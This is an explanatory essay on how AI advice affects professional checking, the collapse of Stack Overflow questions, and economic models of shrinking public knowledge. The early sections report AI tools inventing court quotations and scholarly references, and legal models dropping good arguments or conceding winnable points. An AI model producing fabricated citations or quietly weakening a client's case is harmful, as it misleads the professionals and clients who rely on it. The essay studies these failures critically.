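Knowing that AI answers can be wrong doesn't guarantee that a professional will check them properly. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The next day, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Brinsa notes that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Reading the cases and rebuilding the argument could take a day, far longer than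 the seconds needed to delete quotation marks.

In all three cases, the opposing side challenged the false material. Unlike physicians and programmers, lawyers have the unusual protection of an opponent who gains by finding their mistakes. That protection weakens if both sides rely on AI. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers after learning that both sides had used AI to argue.

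Scientific publishing depends on reviewers who have less reason to look up every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 references from 2025 alone. Journals and preprint site moderators had caught only a fraction of them.

### Fewer fakes and subtler mistakes

Invented citations in court may now be declining. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The latest figures could still rise as Charlotin finds more rulings. He mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider the total large. If he is right, more careful lawyers explain little of the improvement.

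The mistakes that remain take more skill to catch. Hicks points out that a lookup tool will show that a cited case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to judge whether it supports the argument. Finding out whether a later court has overturned it usually requires a paid service. If a brief concedes a point that the client could have won, only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to notice. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions, dropped good arguments or relied on rulings that courts had set aside.

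A fall in invented cases is weak evidence that legal work is becoming more reliable, because a court can easily record that a case does not exist but may never learn that a lawyer left out the best argument.

### When fewer errors make up for weaker checks

A better model can leave fewer uncaught mistakes even if people check its answers less carefully. Suppose a reviewer looks at 1,000 answers, 5% of which are wrong, and catches 60% of the errors, missing 20. The firm then buys a better model that is wrong 2% of the time. The reviewer, who now seldom finds an error, becomes less attentive and catches only 30% of them, but this leaves 14 missed errors in the next 1,000 answers.

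| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 30 | 6 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 14 |

The client receives six fewer errors. In this example, the better model could not have increased the number, because even a reviewer who approved everything would let through only 20, the same as before. A smaller improvement could have increased it. If the new model were wrong 3% of the time, the less attentive reviewer would catch nine of its 30 errors and let 21 through, one more than before.

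The catch rates are invented but not unreasonable, since the Python programmers described earlier caught only about half of the wrong assertions.

Counting errors can be misleading if some are much worse than others. Suppose four of the older model's 50 errors were severe, and the reviewer caught three of them. The better model makes far fewer minor errors but still makes four severe ones, and the reviewer now catches only one, so three severe errors get through instead of one. If a minor error costs $100 to fix and a severe one costs $100,000, the total cost of the missed errors rises from $101,900 to $301,100, even though there are fewer of them.

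An error rate doesn't show whether the errors are independent. If 1,000 accountants each make their own mistakes, one who asks a colleague about a doubtful point will often get a different answer and look further. If they all ask the same model about a new tax rule and it is wrong, the colleague will confirm the mistake, 1,000 clients may file incorrect returns, and the tax authority may be the first to notice.

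Errors may also occur mainly in unusual cases. Fourteen errors in 1,000 answers is a rate of 1.4%, which many patients might accept. But if all 14 are among the 50 answers about rare conditions, the rate for those patients is 28%. Physicians also have the least experience with these conditions, which makes the answers harder to check. A hospital that tracks only the average error rate won't see the problem.

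### Can machines take over the checking?

Having machines do the checking is one way around the limits of human attention. Programmers already use tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A test is equally thorough however often it runs, but it covers only the inputs someone chose. A function that averages a list of numbers could pass a hundred tests and still crash on an empty list.

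A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input within stated limits. The AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI will have to try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine thoroughly, so nobody has to read the whole proof.

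Computer checking can work on a scale that human reviewers could not match. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines. In the 1990s, mathematicians needed months to check Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof.

Machine-checked proof is also being used on ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many other programs use, and had found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They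 show that these programs will not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of one kind of chip running Linux.

These are strong guarantees, but nobody can prove a legal opinion or a diagnosis in this way. A second AI model could review such answers instead. Suppose it reviews 1,000 answers from the better model, of which 20 are wrong. If the two models tend to make different mistakes, the second might flag 18 of them. If they learned from much the same text and share 12 of those errors, it can flag at most eight. The user can't tell from the models' agreement which case applies.

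Checking against independent records avoids this problem. Hicks describes a connector that lets chat assistants search a database of real court decisions, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. But giving a model access to documents doesn't guarantee that it will use them correctly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found legal research tools with retrieval still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

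### Deciding what to prove

A proof establishes only the property someone chose to prove. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting function always returns its results in order. A function that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a proof that an image-processing library never crashes would still hold if the library turned every photograph upside down.

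Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification (the precise statement of what a program should do) and the assumptions behind it. They work for a company that sells verification, so they stand to gain if part of the work remains hard. But Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

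An AI can also propose the specification. A person would still have to judge whether it is the right one, but this may be a much better use of their time than reviewing the code. A specification is often far shorter than the program and its proof, and a mistake in it affects everything that follows.

Judging whether a software specification covers everything it should requires knowledge of the subject as well as of programming. A hospital could prove that the software in a drug pump never exceeds the maximum dose. The proof would not help a patient with weak kidneys if nobody had specified a lower maximum for such patients, or a patient who should have been on a different drug. A chat assistant might raise both problems if asked, but someone would still have to decide whether it had missed any others.

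*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes between believing something because the source is reliable and believing it because one understands the reasons. Hila argues that reliable AI answers discourage people from seeking that understanding, which leaves them less able to do their professional duties. The argument is philosophical rather than empirical. Machine-checked proofs are a partial counterexample, since people can safely rely on a proof that nobody has read, but only if someone understood the subject well enough to specify what the proof had to show.

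Professionals learn much of what they need to know to check an answer from cases that went wrong. An anaesthetist who has treated patients for whom the standard dose limit was too high knows that dosing software needs an exception for them. One who has only approved the software's doses may never have had a reason to question the limit.

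## What happens to public technical knowledge when questions go to private chats?

People also learn from other people's mistakes, and programmers have long shared theirs on public question-and-answer sites. The largest is Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008 and has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. A programmer who asks a chat assistant instead usually gets an answer much sooner, but nobody else can read it.

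### What a public question leaves behind

Suppose a programmer updates a library, their program crashes, and they ask about it on Stack Overflow. One stranger suggests going back to the old version of the library. Another points out that the old version has a security hole and explains how to fix the program instead. Readers vote for the second answer, and someone corrects a mistake in its code. Two years later, a comment warns that the fix stopped working in version 3. Anyone who searches for the error message can find both answers, their votes and dates, and the warning.

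A chat assistant might suggest the same fix, but nobody else would see it and correct it. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) points out that no community checks private chats with AI, and that the chats leave no searchable archive. The same can happen inside a company. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes teams in which five people separately ask an AI the same question, get five slightly different answers, and write none of them down.

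The questions themselves are useful too, because when hundreds of people publicly ask how to do the same thing, a software library's authors can see that their documentation is unclear. If those people ask a chat assistant instead, only the company that runs it could notice the pattern.

### From 207,204 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow peaked at 207,204 in March 2014. In July 2026 it was 1,442, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), which took its figures from Stack Overflow's public database.

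| Period | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,100 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,800 |

Cornelißen reports newer figures from the same database: 1,019 questions in August 2026 and 969 in September. The monthly counts depend on when someone runs the query. The later query gives fewer questions for July than PPC Land did (1,175) but more for June (1,705, compared with 1,076). The database excludes deleted questions, which could explain why a count falls but not why it rises. These differences are much smaller than the overall decline. The true decline is probably steeper, because moderators and users have had more time to delete old questions than new ones.

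The count covers only questions, not answers, edits or reading. Reading fell much less at first. Stack Overflow (2023) put that year's traffic about 5% below the 2022 level, while new questions fell by 41% over the full year. More recently, 64% of the developers surveyed in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) said they visited the site less for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more to check the sources of AI answers. The survey doesn't show how many visits the site has lost in total.

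### How much of the fall is due to AI?

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the monthly number of questions on Stack Overflow was already 47% below its peak, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) traces the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing more questions, and faster. It includes a first-hand account of giving up on asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, in which 49% ran into an obstacle such as closure, silence or an unexplained negative score. The growing archive may also have reduced the need for new questions, since a programmer who finds an old answer has no reason to ask.

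Even so, the number of questions had been falling much more slowly, by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. If that rate had continued, people would have asked roughly 817,000 questions in 2025, but they asked 108,981. The existing trend would therefore account for about two-fifths of the drop between 2022 and 2025, and something new for the rest.

The best early evidence that ChatGPT was responsible comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom lived where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at. The comparison removes the effect of anything that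 affected all five sites equally, such as a holiday.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, including answers, fell by a third in the six months after ChatGPT's release, from about 60,000 to 40,000. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, so researchers compared Stack Overflow with other sites, including ones used in Russia and China. They estimated that posts fell by about 25% relative to those sites by the end of April 2023, and by an average of 15% over the six months. They consider 25% a lower bound because some people in Russia and China were using ChatGPT too, which may have reduced posts on the comparison sites. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* used other methods and arrived at a similar figure, a 28% reduction in questions by May 2023.

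Nobody can repeat this comparison with recent data, because models soon became good at mathematics and available in Russia and China, so the other sites no longer show what would have happened without AI. Moderators also went on strike in the summer of 2023 over the site's policy on AI-generated content. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* lists the strike among the reasons the fall since 2022 can't be put down to AI alone. But the strike ended in August 2023, so it doesn't easily explain why questions were still disappearing three years later.

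The pattern across programming languages is more informative. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 30 languages until November 2025, when the number of questions was about 80% below the earlier trend. The number fell faster for languages that already had more questions on the site, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found much the same in 2023. AI would produce this pattern because models answer best where they had the most text to learn from, whereas unfriendly moderation would probably have driven people away from every language.

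Some questions may have moved to other public or semi-public places, such as GitHub, where programmers share code, or group chats on Discord. This is hard to measure, but the evidence from GitHub isn't encouraging. *Coding Alone?* tracked individual developers there and found that the link between their output and their participation in public discussion and review had weakened. Contact between developers also declined, though less among those who had not worked together before.

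AI is probably the main reason for the fall since 2022, although the only estimates with a proper comparison group cover its first six months.

### Were the lost questions worth keeping?

The public would have lost very little if people had stopped asking only questions that the archive already answered, and early data partly fit this pattern. Neha Sharma and Simin Li examined about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they counted a question as novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing combinations of topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. Sharma concluded that the space left for people is "where problems haven't been solved before".

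Tags are a rough measure of novelty. A beginner asking an easy question about two obscure tools may create a new combination of tags, while an expert reporting a serious bug in a popular library may use the same tags as thousands of earlier questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues instead used votes to measure the quality of posts and found no significant change, so the posts lost to ChatGPT were not only bad ones.

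The later fall was too large to consist only of repeat questions. If 1,700 extra questions were an increase of 3.9%, people would otherwise have asked about 43,000 novel questions a month. Stack Overflow received 969 questions in September 2026, so even if all of them were novel, novel questions had fallen by about 98%.

Difficult questions now make up a larger share of the total, though far fewer of them are being asked. Han and colleagues had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python programming. The table applies the shares they found to the monthly totals that Cornelißen reports for the whole site, which assumes that other languages followed a similar pattern.

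| | November 2022 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on Stack Overflow | 109,120 | 4,166 |
| Share rated advanced | 15% | 53.8% |
| Implied number of advanced questions | 16,400 | 2,200 |

The number of advanced questions would thus have fallen by about 86%. The ratings may overstate the change in their share, since the code people posted became only about 5% more complex than the earlier trend predicted. If so, the number fell even further.

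Sharma and Li's result therefore seems to describe an early stage, when models could answer routine questions but often failed on unusual ones. As models improved, people asked them harder questions too. But a question missing from the site wasn't necessarily answered by an AI. Some programmers may have stopped posting hard problems because they no longer expected anyone there to solve them.

Researchers disagree about which contributors left first. Kim and colleagues found that people who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly asked questions wrote more, but their answers increasingly resembled ChatGPT's and askers accepted a smaller share of them. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, which also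 found that the most highly rated ones were leaving disproportionately. But SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven related sites in which the committed regulars barely changed. On the sites whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active a year after joining fell by almost half.

These studies cover different sites and periods, so the numbers of experts and newcomers may both have fallen. Losing experts reduces the chance of a good answer now, and losing newcomers leaves fewer people to answer questions later, because many who answer on these sites started by asking basic questions.

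The person with the question may still be better off. They get an answer in seconds, and no moderator closes the question as a duplicate. The harm falls mostly on others, such as the next programmer to run into a new bug, who can't find out that somebody has already solved it.

### Wikipedia has lost readers, but far fewer

Wikipedia's decline is much smaller. PPC Land reports that human visits fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because visits by programs that collect web pages increased by more than human visits fell. The accuracy of the 8% figure depends on how well the method used can distinguish people from programs, some of which imitate human readers.

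In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, attributed the decline in visits to the site to the effect of generative AI and social media on how people look for information. It noted that search engines now answer many questions directly, often with material from Wikipedia, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

Some evidence suggests that editing has declined too. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which both views and edits fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT would write. As on Stack Overflow, people seem to have withdrawn most where AI was the best substitute. Kim and colleagues also mention interviews in which experienced editors said they used AI to contribute on new topics, while newcomers had AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking Wikipedia's guidelines.

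Wikipedia may be less vulnerable than Stack Overflow because its editors can write articles without waiting for someone to ask a question. But editors usually start as readers, and someone who reads a chat assistant's summary instead of the article won't see mistakes that might have prompted a first edit.

### What will future models learn from?

Stack Overflow was an important source of training text for early models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worried in 2024 that models would discourage people from posting and so reduce the supply of text for training later models. Text written by models seemed to them a poor replacement, and they compared training on it to making a photocopy of a photocopy.

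Since 2024, new questions on Stack Overflow have almost disappeared, but so far this has not stopped models from becoming far better at programming. A shortage of public questions is more likely to affect new tools, which the old archive doesn't cover. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) searched forum questions from July 2024 to July 2025 for ones that many people viewed but whose wording a model predicted poorly. Its examples are all about new tools for building AI applications.

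Models can learn about new tools in other ways. Suppose a new version of a library renames one function and introduces a bug that loses data when two people save at the same moment.

The documentation will probably mention the new name, and an assistant with retrieval can look it up on the day of release, although retrieval can return outdated pages. But documentation explains how software should behave, and its writers can't describe a bug they don't know about.

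Code is a more complete source than documentation. A model that reads the library's own code can find the new name even if the documentation leaves it out, and might spot the bug. Other programs show how people use the library, but often not what they tried first or why it failed. On Stack Overflow, people explained their failed attempts when they asked for help.

Conversations with users contain many such failures. If a thousand people tell the same assistant that their data has vanished, the assistant's company could detect the bug and train its next model on the solution. It may struggle to learn which answers worked, because a user who ends a chat may have fixed the problem or given up. The library's developers and rival AI companies would learn nothing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that such private data gives leading companies an advantage over new competitors, who could once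 train on the same public questions as everyone else.

Models can also produce their own evidence by running code. AI companies already train models by having them write programs and rewarding those that pass tests. A model could install the new version of the library, call every function and find the renamed one in seconds. This avoids the photocopy problem because the result comes from the software, not from another model's text. But the model would find the lost data only if it tested what happens when two users save at once.

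Bugs like this often appear only when many people are using a program, and developers use AI less at that stage. In the Stack Overflow survey, 61% of those who develop with AI used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems already in service.

Stack Overflow has launched a test version of an exchange where AI agents post solutions and verify each other's. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that its critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. The company also sells its archive for training AI, so it has good reason to play down the decline. An exchange for agents could still restore much of the public record if the agents test solutions by running them. If they only read the solutions, agents built on the same model may approve the same mistakes.

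Programming is the easiest case, because a computer can often check an answer easily. A model can't run a test to find out whether a new drug causes a rare rash or how a local court applies a new filing rule. If physicians and lawyers discuss such cases only with a private assistant, their colleagues and the next model may have nothing to learn from. Economists have begun to model whether such losses could leave a whole society knowing less.

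## Could better AI advice shrink what a society knows?

Better AI advice should improve each person's decisions, but people who get good advice may learn less for themselves and then have less to pass on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off. In the model, an AI that helps every user can still reduce the knowledge they share, in the worst case to nothing, an outcome the paper calls *knowledge collapse*. The paper describes its analysis as "purely theoretical" and does not estimate the model's quantities from data.

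### Two kinds of knowledge from the same effort

The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. Good decisions require both *general knowledge*, which is useful to everyone, and *specific knowledge* of the case at hand. A physician has to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient. Specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge.
2. The same effort produces both. A physician who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also a little about the disease.
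3. The general part mostly benefits other people. One physician adds too little to the shared stock to gain from it personally, so people decide how much effort to make by what they will learn about their own case. A programmer who fixes a rare bug has a similarly weak reason to explain it on Stack Overflow.
4. AI supplies specific knowledge. It helps with this patient but adds nothing to what anyone knows about the disease.

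The AI therefore takes away people's reason to make the effort that used to produce general knowledge as a by-product.

### How the stock of knowledge changes

The stock of general knowledge follows this rule from one period to the next:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t)) + Σ²

- X(t) is the stock of general knowledge in period t. Formally it is a precision, so 1/X is how uncertain people are about the general facts.
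- E(t) is the total effort that people in a community put into learning during the period.
- λ is how much a unit of effort adds to the stock.
- Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, for example because new diseases and treatments appear.

Effort raises the stock from X to X + λE, and then change makes part of it out of date. Suppose Σ² = 0.25 and effort stays constant at λE = 1. The stock settles at about 1.56, where each period's learning replaces what has gone out of date. If effort then halves, the next period's stock is 1/(1/(1.56 + 0.5) + 0.25), or about 1.36, and it keeps falling toward about 1.19.

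| Periods after the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort unchanged (λE = 1) | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Effort halved (λE = 0.5) | 1.56 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| No effort (λE = 0) | 1.56 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0 |

Halving effort shrinks the stock of knowledge by only about a quarter, because a smaller stock loses less when the world changes. The stock also can't exceed 1/Σ², which is 4 here, however hard people work.

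Suppose a person's judgement of the general facts is good enough for a decision if it falls within one unit of the truth. The chance of this, p(X), is 79% when X is 1.56, 72% when X is 1.19 and 43% when X is 0.32.

### Why accurate AI reduces effort

So far effort has been fixed, but in the model people choose it. Let Y be the precision of a person's specific knowledge:

Y = Y₀ + ke + A

Here Y₀ is what the person knows about the case without trying, e is their own effort, k is how much a unit of effort adds, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both the general and the specific judgement are good enough, so its chance of success is p(X) × p(Y). People increase their effort until the burden of a little more would outweigh the benefit.

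Better AI reduces that gain. If Y is 1, one more unit raises the chance that the specific judgement is good enough from 68% to 84%. If an AI has already brought Y to 5, another unit raises it only from 97% to 99%. For example, a physician who already has an excellent assessment of a patient gains little by spending another hour on the case.

A large stock of general knowledge, by contrast, gives people more reason to learn, because it makes specific knowledge more useful. When X is 1.56, the improvement from 68% to 84% raises the chance of a successful decision by about 13 percentage points. When X is 0.32, it raises that chance by only about seven. So when people learn less, they leave the next generation with less reason to learn.

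### When the decline becomes a trap

Whether this feedback leads to collapse depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. A 10% smaller reward reduces effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by about 34% if it is 4.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that collapse can become a trap only if the elasticity is above 4. This threshold comes from what happens when the stock is close to zero. If the stock shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a ten-thousandth, while the reward for effort falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of exactly 4, people's effort falls to (1/10)⁴, which is also a ten-thousandth. With a higher elasticity, it falls further, so people no longer do enough to maintain even the tiny stock that remains.

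The following example uses an elasticity of 6 and assumes that each person's effort adds little to their own specific knowledge. Without AI, the stock settles at 1.56, as before. Better AI reduces the effort people make at any given stock.

| Reduction in effort at any given stock | Stock in the healthy state | Stock below which knowledge collapses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1.36 | 0.45 |
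| 20% | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| 25% | No healthy state | Any |

The first three rows have two stable outcomes, the healthy state and zero, and a society's starting stock determines which it reaches. A society that starts at 0.5 would recover without AI but decline to zero with the AI in the third row. In the last row, every society declines to zero. A small improvement in AI can therefore have a large effect if it eliminates the healthy state, even though earlier improvements seemed to do only moderate damage.

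If the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap. Any society that starts with some general knowledge moves towards a single positive level, although more accurate AI still lowers that level.

### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best

Even without a trap, welfare can be highest when AI advice is less than perfectly accurate. In the next example, the elasticity is 1, Y₀ is 1, and one person's effort again has little effect on their own Y and is only a small burden.

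| AI accuracy (A) | Long-run stock (X) | General judgement good enough | Specific judgement good enough | Both good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 79% | 68% | 54% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 70% | 84% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 45% | 97% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 23% | 99.7% | 23% |

A moderately accurate AI helps because it corrects many mistakes about individual cases while people still learn enough to maintain much of the shared stock of general knowledge. As accuracy rises further, few such mistakes remain to correct, and the loss of general knowledge matters more. Nobody in the last row would gain by being the only one to give up the AI, since one person's effort can't restore the shared stock.

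Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak as AI accuracy increases, provided people know at least a certain minimum about their own cases without effort or AI. In some cases, welfare is highest when AI accuracy is zero. They don't estimate where the peak lies, so the model can't show whether today's AI is less or more accurate than that level.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. A patient with an infection can benefit from the right antibiotic without understanding bacteria. If an AI recommends a complete course of action and the user only has to follow it, the user's general knowledge may matter much less than it does in the table.

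### Limiting how accurate AI can be

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a two-stage policy for a society at risk of the trap. A regulator would first suppress AI recommendations altogether, so people have to learn for themselves and rebuild the stock of knowledge. It would then allow AI again but permanently add enough noise to its recommendations to hold accuracy at the best level. A society with a large enough stock could skip the first stage, and one whose AI was still below that level of accuracy wouldn't need a limit. The policy can't help if the stock is already so low that it would collapse even without AI.

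They judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so harm during a temporary ban counts for nothing, however long the ban lasts. A real government would have to answer to patients who received worse treatment during it.

A limit would also be very hard to enforce. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that no company has a reason to make its own product worse, and that countries would struggle to define a common limit or verify that others kept to it. They think restrictions within a single profession are more realistic, since some professions already regulate how their members give advice.

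A better option in the model is to share what people learn with more people. If two communities that had learned separately pool their knowledge, each unit of effort benefits more people. This raises the stock of knowledge, which encourages more effort. Wider sharing improves welfare whatever the elasticity, and nobody has to receive worse advice. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the centre that published the paper, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, wants public institutions to reward people for checking claims, because markets pay for private predictions and neglect shared knowledge.

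Sharing knowledge more widely also offers limited protection. The accuracy of AI advice that a society can tolerate before its knowledge collapses completely grows only with the logarithm of the size of its knowledge-sharing community, so each doubling of that size raises the limit by the same small amount.

### Would people really stop learning?

Nobody has measured the elasticity that the trap depends on. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely. Physicians, lawyers and engineers have reason to keep learning because they face legal liability and have licences and reputations to protect, and many people learn because they are curious. Someone who just wants to finish a form has less reason to keep learning once an AI can fill it in.

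Some people do reduce their effort, as the students with ChatGPT did in Barcaui's trial. But we can't estimate the elasticity from that trial, because nobody knows how much ChatGPT reduced the reward for studying. The students' average response over a few weeks could also be very different from a profession's response over decades.

Professional norms would prevent the trap if they kept the elasticity below 4, but general knowledge could still decline a long way. Requiring a minimum effort would give stronger protection. In the first example, if training requirements kept λE from falling below 0.5, the stock would never settle below 1.19, however good the AI became. The requirements would have to produce real learning, because a course that students complete by copying AI answers would add little.

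People might also put the time they save to better use. A physician who spends less time on routine diagnoses could investigate an unusual disease and publish the results. Kallel and El Louadi say that if this happened systematically, the model's central mechanism would fail. AI can also make each hour of effort more useful to others, such as by helping a physician write up a difficult case for publication. If effort halved but λ doubled, the stock would stay at 1.56.

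Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no older generation whose main purpose is to pass on knowledge. Everyone in it lives for one period and learns only in order to handle their own case. Robbins compares the missing generation to grandmothers, who have long helped the young survive and learn. Senior physicians who write guidelines and teach would be a professional equivalent, and an AI that diagnoses individual patients doesn't take away their reason to do that work.

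Robbins is right that such people would change the result, and even a small group could change it a lot. If they contributed a tenth of the original learning, the stock of knowledge would settle at about 0.58 even if everyone else stopped contributing. It could not collapse to zero, but it would still be little more than a third of its original level.

This group also needs successors, who will be difficult to produce if firms train fewer juniors. Robbins proposes paid positions in medicine, law, engineering and education for people with decades of experience, who would correct the general knowledge that AI systems draw on. These positions would preserve their contribution for a time, but wouldn't by themselves produce successors.

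### When AI makes the discoveries

A stronger objection is that AI now produces general knowledge itself. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

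The result is available to everyone, including people who didn't help find it. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis was true, and those theorems now hold without that assumption. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from biology, where other researchers can use the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension on data that AI generates without human effort. They add a constant amount, here called S, to each period's learning:

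1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE(t) + S) + Σ²

If S is positive, the stock of knowledge can no longer fall to zero. More accurate AI advice still lowers the stock by discouraging human effort, and a larger S raises it. They conclude that their main results hold as long as AI can't fully replace human learning.

That conclusion depends on S staying fixed while advice improves, but the same technical progress is likely to increase both. If S reached 1, AI would contribute as much as people originally did, and the stock would stay at 1.56 or higher even if everyone stopped learning. In the welfare example, the chance that both judgements were good enough would then rise to about 77% with an AI of accuracy 4, instead of falling to 44%. The most pessimistic results therefore depend on AI contributing much less to general knowledge than to individual decisions.

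AI can also help by finding and combining what people already know. Another extension of the model includes this effect, and the main results still hold if sharing doesn't improve too rapidly. In the same example, an AI with accuracy 4 would reduce effort by about 94% at a stock of 1.56. To keep the stock at that level, better sharing would have to make each unit of effort about 17 times as useful to the community. That is a lot to expect from better searching and summarising, but AI can now make discoveries as well.

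How far the mathematics of 2026 counts against the model depends partly on whether people have to understand a discovery for it to add to what a society knows. Alpöge has not published a version of the proof that people can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can use the result, but they have so far learned less from it than they might have from a proof that explained why it is true.

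The discovery also drew on an expert's knowledge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge's account, in which the mathematician guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. At least in this case, AI made expertise more productive. We don't know whether future discoveries will need a comparable expert.

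Mathematics, like programming, suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the result. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create new knowledge in games, algorithm search and formal proofs, but expect it to create less where checking is slow or expensive.

### What happens when everyone asks the same AI

A society can also know as much as before but combine its knowledge badly. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model people who each start with an independent, imperfect estimate of the same quantity and receive no further evidence. The best possible answer is the average of all the estimates, but people revise theirs by listening to those around them until everyone agrees.

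Suppose 200 city physicians and 100 rural ones estimate how often a drug causes a side effect. The city physicians' estimates average 10% and the rural ones' 16%, so the best answer is 12%. If each physician is five times as likely to be connected to any given physician in their own group as to one in the other group, they eventually agree on about 11.4%. This is below 12% because the city physicians make up 67% of the total but end up with 76% of the influence.

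Now add an AI that learns from what people currently believe and tells everyone a single answer. Its output follows this rule:

a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × m(t)

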